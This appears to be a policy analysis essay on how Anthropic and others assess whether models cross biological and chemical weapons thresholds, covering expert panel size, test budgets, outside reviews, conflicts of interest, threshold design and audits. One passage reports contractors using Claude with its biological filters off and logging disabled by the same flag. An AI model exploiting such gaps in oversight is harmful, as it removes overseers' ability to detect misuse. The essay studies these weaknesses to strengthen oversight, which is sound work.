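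Anthropic's rule for CB-2 requires at least three top grades regardless of panel size, which is especially awkward for a panel of three. If Anthropic applied the rule to the chemists separately, all three would have to give the top grade. Suppose a model really was as good as a world-leading chemist, and each expert independently had a 70% chance of giving it the top grade. All three would do so only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), while at least three experts on a panel of nine would do so more than 99% of the time. Real experts tend to make some of the same mistakes, which narrows the gap, but a panel under a rule like this still needs more than three people.

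MCNAIR also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on the RNA design test. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had a graphics processor, a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and up to two hours of tool use. MCNAIR priced the tokens at $50 and comparable researchers' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

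In pay alone, two to three hours of a researcher's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. MCNAIR's lower estimate presumably allows for other costs or for people who finished early. A well-funded weapons team would spend more than $50. The concern is reasonable because Mythos 5 improved on most measures of this test when Anthropic gave it more time and access to earlier attempts. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to raise the spending limit, publish scores at several levels of spending, or justify the limit it had chosen.

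A better score might not have changed the decision, because Anthropic treats such tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence of CB-2. But if the model had clearly outperformed the best people, the experts' criticisms could have been harder to rely on.

MCNAIR's strongest objection was that no third party had checked the biological and chemical assessment before release. It inferred this because Anthropic had not disclosed any such check, so an unpublished one may exist. For other risks, such as those from models acting autonomously, Anthropic had given outside organizations a version close to the final Mythos 5.1. Outside specialists did help test the model for biological and chemical risks, but testing a model is different from judging whether all the evidence supports the company's conclusion.

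MCNAIR's agreement is only modest support for Anthropic, because the group had to rely on the company's summary of what the experts found. If the summary left out a serious warning, MCNAIR could not have known.

### Reviews with private access

MCNAIR wanted a third party to see all the private data behind each major decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. It cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as an example of how this could work.

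A review on a different subject shows that a reviewer with access to private material can reject a company's argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR says Anthropic shared additional private material for the review. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. It also criticized a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers the company had miscounted, and asked for a larger sample. A survey of staff opinion is similar to a red-teaming panel, and readers who see only the total can't catch a counting mistake.

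Under its published July 2026 policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers an almost unredacted version of the report, withholding only what it must for legal reasons. Reviewers assess the reasoning, state where they disagree and say whether the public redactions are justified. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

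However, the policy requires an outside review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic could therefore place a model above or below CB-2, the novel weapons threshold, withhold the most important evidence, and still have no duty to seek one.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request reviews and to approve the reviewers. The trust did not request a review of the August Risk Report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one for the next report.

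Outside reviews also come too late to stop a release, though they can improve the next decision. Anthropic ties them to its periodic Risk Reports rather than to new models, and asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. If reviewers had received the August report on the day of publication and taken the full 30 days, they would have finished on 13 September, when Mythos 5 had been out for three months and Mythos 5.1 for 12 days.

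Reviewers may also miss problems that the company has not noticed. Contractors used Claude without its biological filters for almost a year, and the flag that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and that outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it later searched the transcripts. But it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February Risk Report, and in August it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. A reviewer could easily have missed this even after reading the full February report, including the redacted passages.

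Anthropic also had a Claude model review a section of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, the model judged the section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. The section was about misaligned models, not weapons, and a Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude. But this reviewer could compare the company's conclusions with its internal records, which outsiders could not do for the expert panels.

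### Experts chosen and paid by developers

Developers choose the specialists who test their models and often hire them through contractors. A firm that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid causing trouble, but a biosecurity firm that finds danger also creates demand for more biosecurity testing, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict. The developer's control over whom to ask, what to ask them and which of their findings to publish is a more certain problem.

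SecureBio has several of these ties. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how the organization licenses its tests to several leading developers and assesses models for them before release. SecureBio has also supplied data for training models and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data. If it reviews a developer's argument about biological risk, it may be reviewing conclusions based partly on its own tests. It also supports government policies that would increase demand for independent evaluators.

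However, SecureBio also has funding from sources other than developers, including a multi-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a part in a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has also published findings that were awkward for a developer, including the low rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol refused high-risk biology prompts.

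Anthropic bars organizations with a financial interest in the company, and people with close personal relationships there, from reviewing its Risk Reports. It also says reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. SecureBio would probably meet that last condition, but so would a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers. These conditions apply to people who review the reports, not to the specialists whose opinions go into them.

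The best reply to the conflict-of-interest objection is that few other people could do the work. Assessing a model's advice on dangerous viruses takes rare expertise, and some of the evidence is too sensitive to share without careful vetting or a security clearance. Anthropic notes that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for reviews of this kind. Barring everyone who has worked for a developer would probably exclude many of the most competent reviewers.

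This is a good argument for using people with ties to the industry, but not for keeping the terms of their work private. A company could say who selected and paid the panel, whether its members approved the published summary and whether they could publish a dissent. Disclosing these terms would not help anyone make a weapon. A government or an independent fund could also pay the same experts for some of the reviews, so that they weren't always working for the developer.

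### Whether thresholds lean toward "not crossed"

Even a fully independent panel would have to apply the company's definition of the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that a definition like CB-2 makes it easier to conclude that a model is below the threshold than above it. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a team build and release a new weapon, so all the evidence is indirect. A company needs evidence covering nearly the whole process to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but it can conclude the opposite by pointing to one part that is missing or uncertain. The essay stresses that a company can do this without acting in bad faith.

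The definition of CB-2, for example, lists four kinds of work that a model might have to support: designing the agent, verifying it, formulating it and spreading it. If a model was good enough at all four, and each test independently had an 80% chance of showing this, all four tests would succeed only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A company that required success on all four tests would wrongly place the model below the threshold more often than not.

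But this bias comes from the burden of proof as much as from the definition. The essay cites Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as an earlier case of a company acting while a model's status was uncertain. In that case, though, the policy required Anthropic to show that the model was below the threshold, so missing evidence counted in favor of protections. Anthropic still applies that burden of proof to CB-1 but not to CB-2, so the essay's argument applies mainly to CB-2.

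A company may still add safeguards after finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, as the extra filters on Fable 5 show. Mowshowitz expects companies to treat a plainly risky model as if it had crossed, and to change a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless.

Fable 5's filters already provided much of what the policy would have required after a CB-2 finding. After such a finding, Anthropic commits to extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It also commits to identifying the most worrying routes and sharing ideas for early detection with policymakers. It recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security, probably close to the fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights, but does not promise to meet that standard alone. A "not crossed" finding mainly let Anthropic decide for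 itself how broad the filters should be and how long to keep them.

The essay proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, each concerning a particular bottleneck. Measurable results, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how much they have to correct it, would trigger protections. The company would set the triggers in advance, and if a model reached one, it would have to justify not adding protections. SecureBio's view that dangerous biological ability will probably emerge along a spectrum also supports having more than one trigger.

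The suggested measurements are the weak part of the proposal, and the essay leaves specialists to define the levels. Anthropic's nearest equivalents, graders' estimates of the time saved and counts of critical errors, have been too noisy for a fixed threshold to mean much. A trigger would have to specify the task, the graders and the comparison model, and the company would have to keep the same task even when a new model did well on it.

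Anthropic has used a simpler trigger for the risks of automated AI research. When it became hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for that capability, Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 even though it had determined that the model was below the threshold. Its current policy says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible, but it says this only in the entry on automated research. A similar rule for biology could require an outside review of any model that specialists rated clearly more capable than Mythos 5, whatever the company concluded about CB-2.

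OpenAI could add a level between High and Critical for models that help people who already have training. Its specialists' warnings about the danger of such help could then count toward placing a model at the new level.

### What legal duties would add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic addresses the law's definitions in a separate compliance document. Outsiders can read the published frameworks, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's specifies how to weigh an expert's impression against a test score.

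Audits could go further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes an Illinois law that will require large developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028. Their value for these decisions will depend on what auditors examine. Anthropic already plans to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but that review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with the same remit could confirm that Anthropic consulted experts and that the right executives approved the report, but might not assess whether three chemists were enough.

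SecureBio argues that independent testing should lead to action, but says that access now varies between companies, developers often decide what outsiders may test, and nothing obliges developers to act on the findings. It wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations of any model the government buys or uses, and to offer some protection from liability to companies that submit to testing and fix the problems found. Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would certify models. In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for legal duties overseen by a government agency, with biological weapons among the risks to prioritize.

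An auditor's most useful power would be access to the experts. By interviewing them and comparing their original grades and comments with the published summary, an auditor could find out whether the company had played down a dissent. An annual audit would still come late for most releases, since in 2026 Anthropic made CB-2 decisions on Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.
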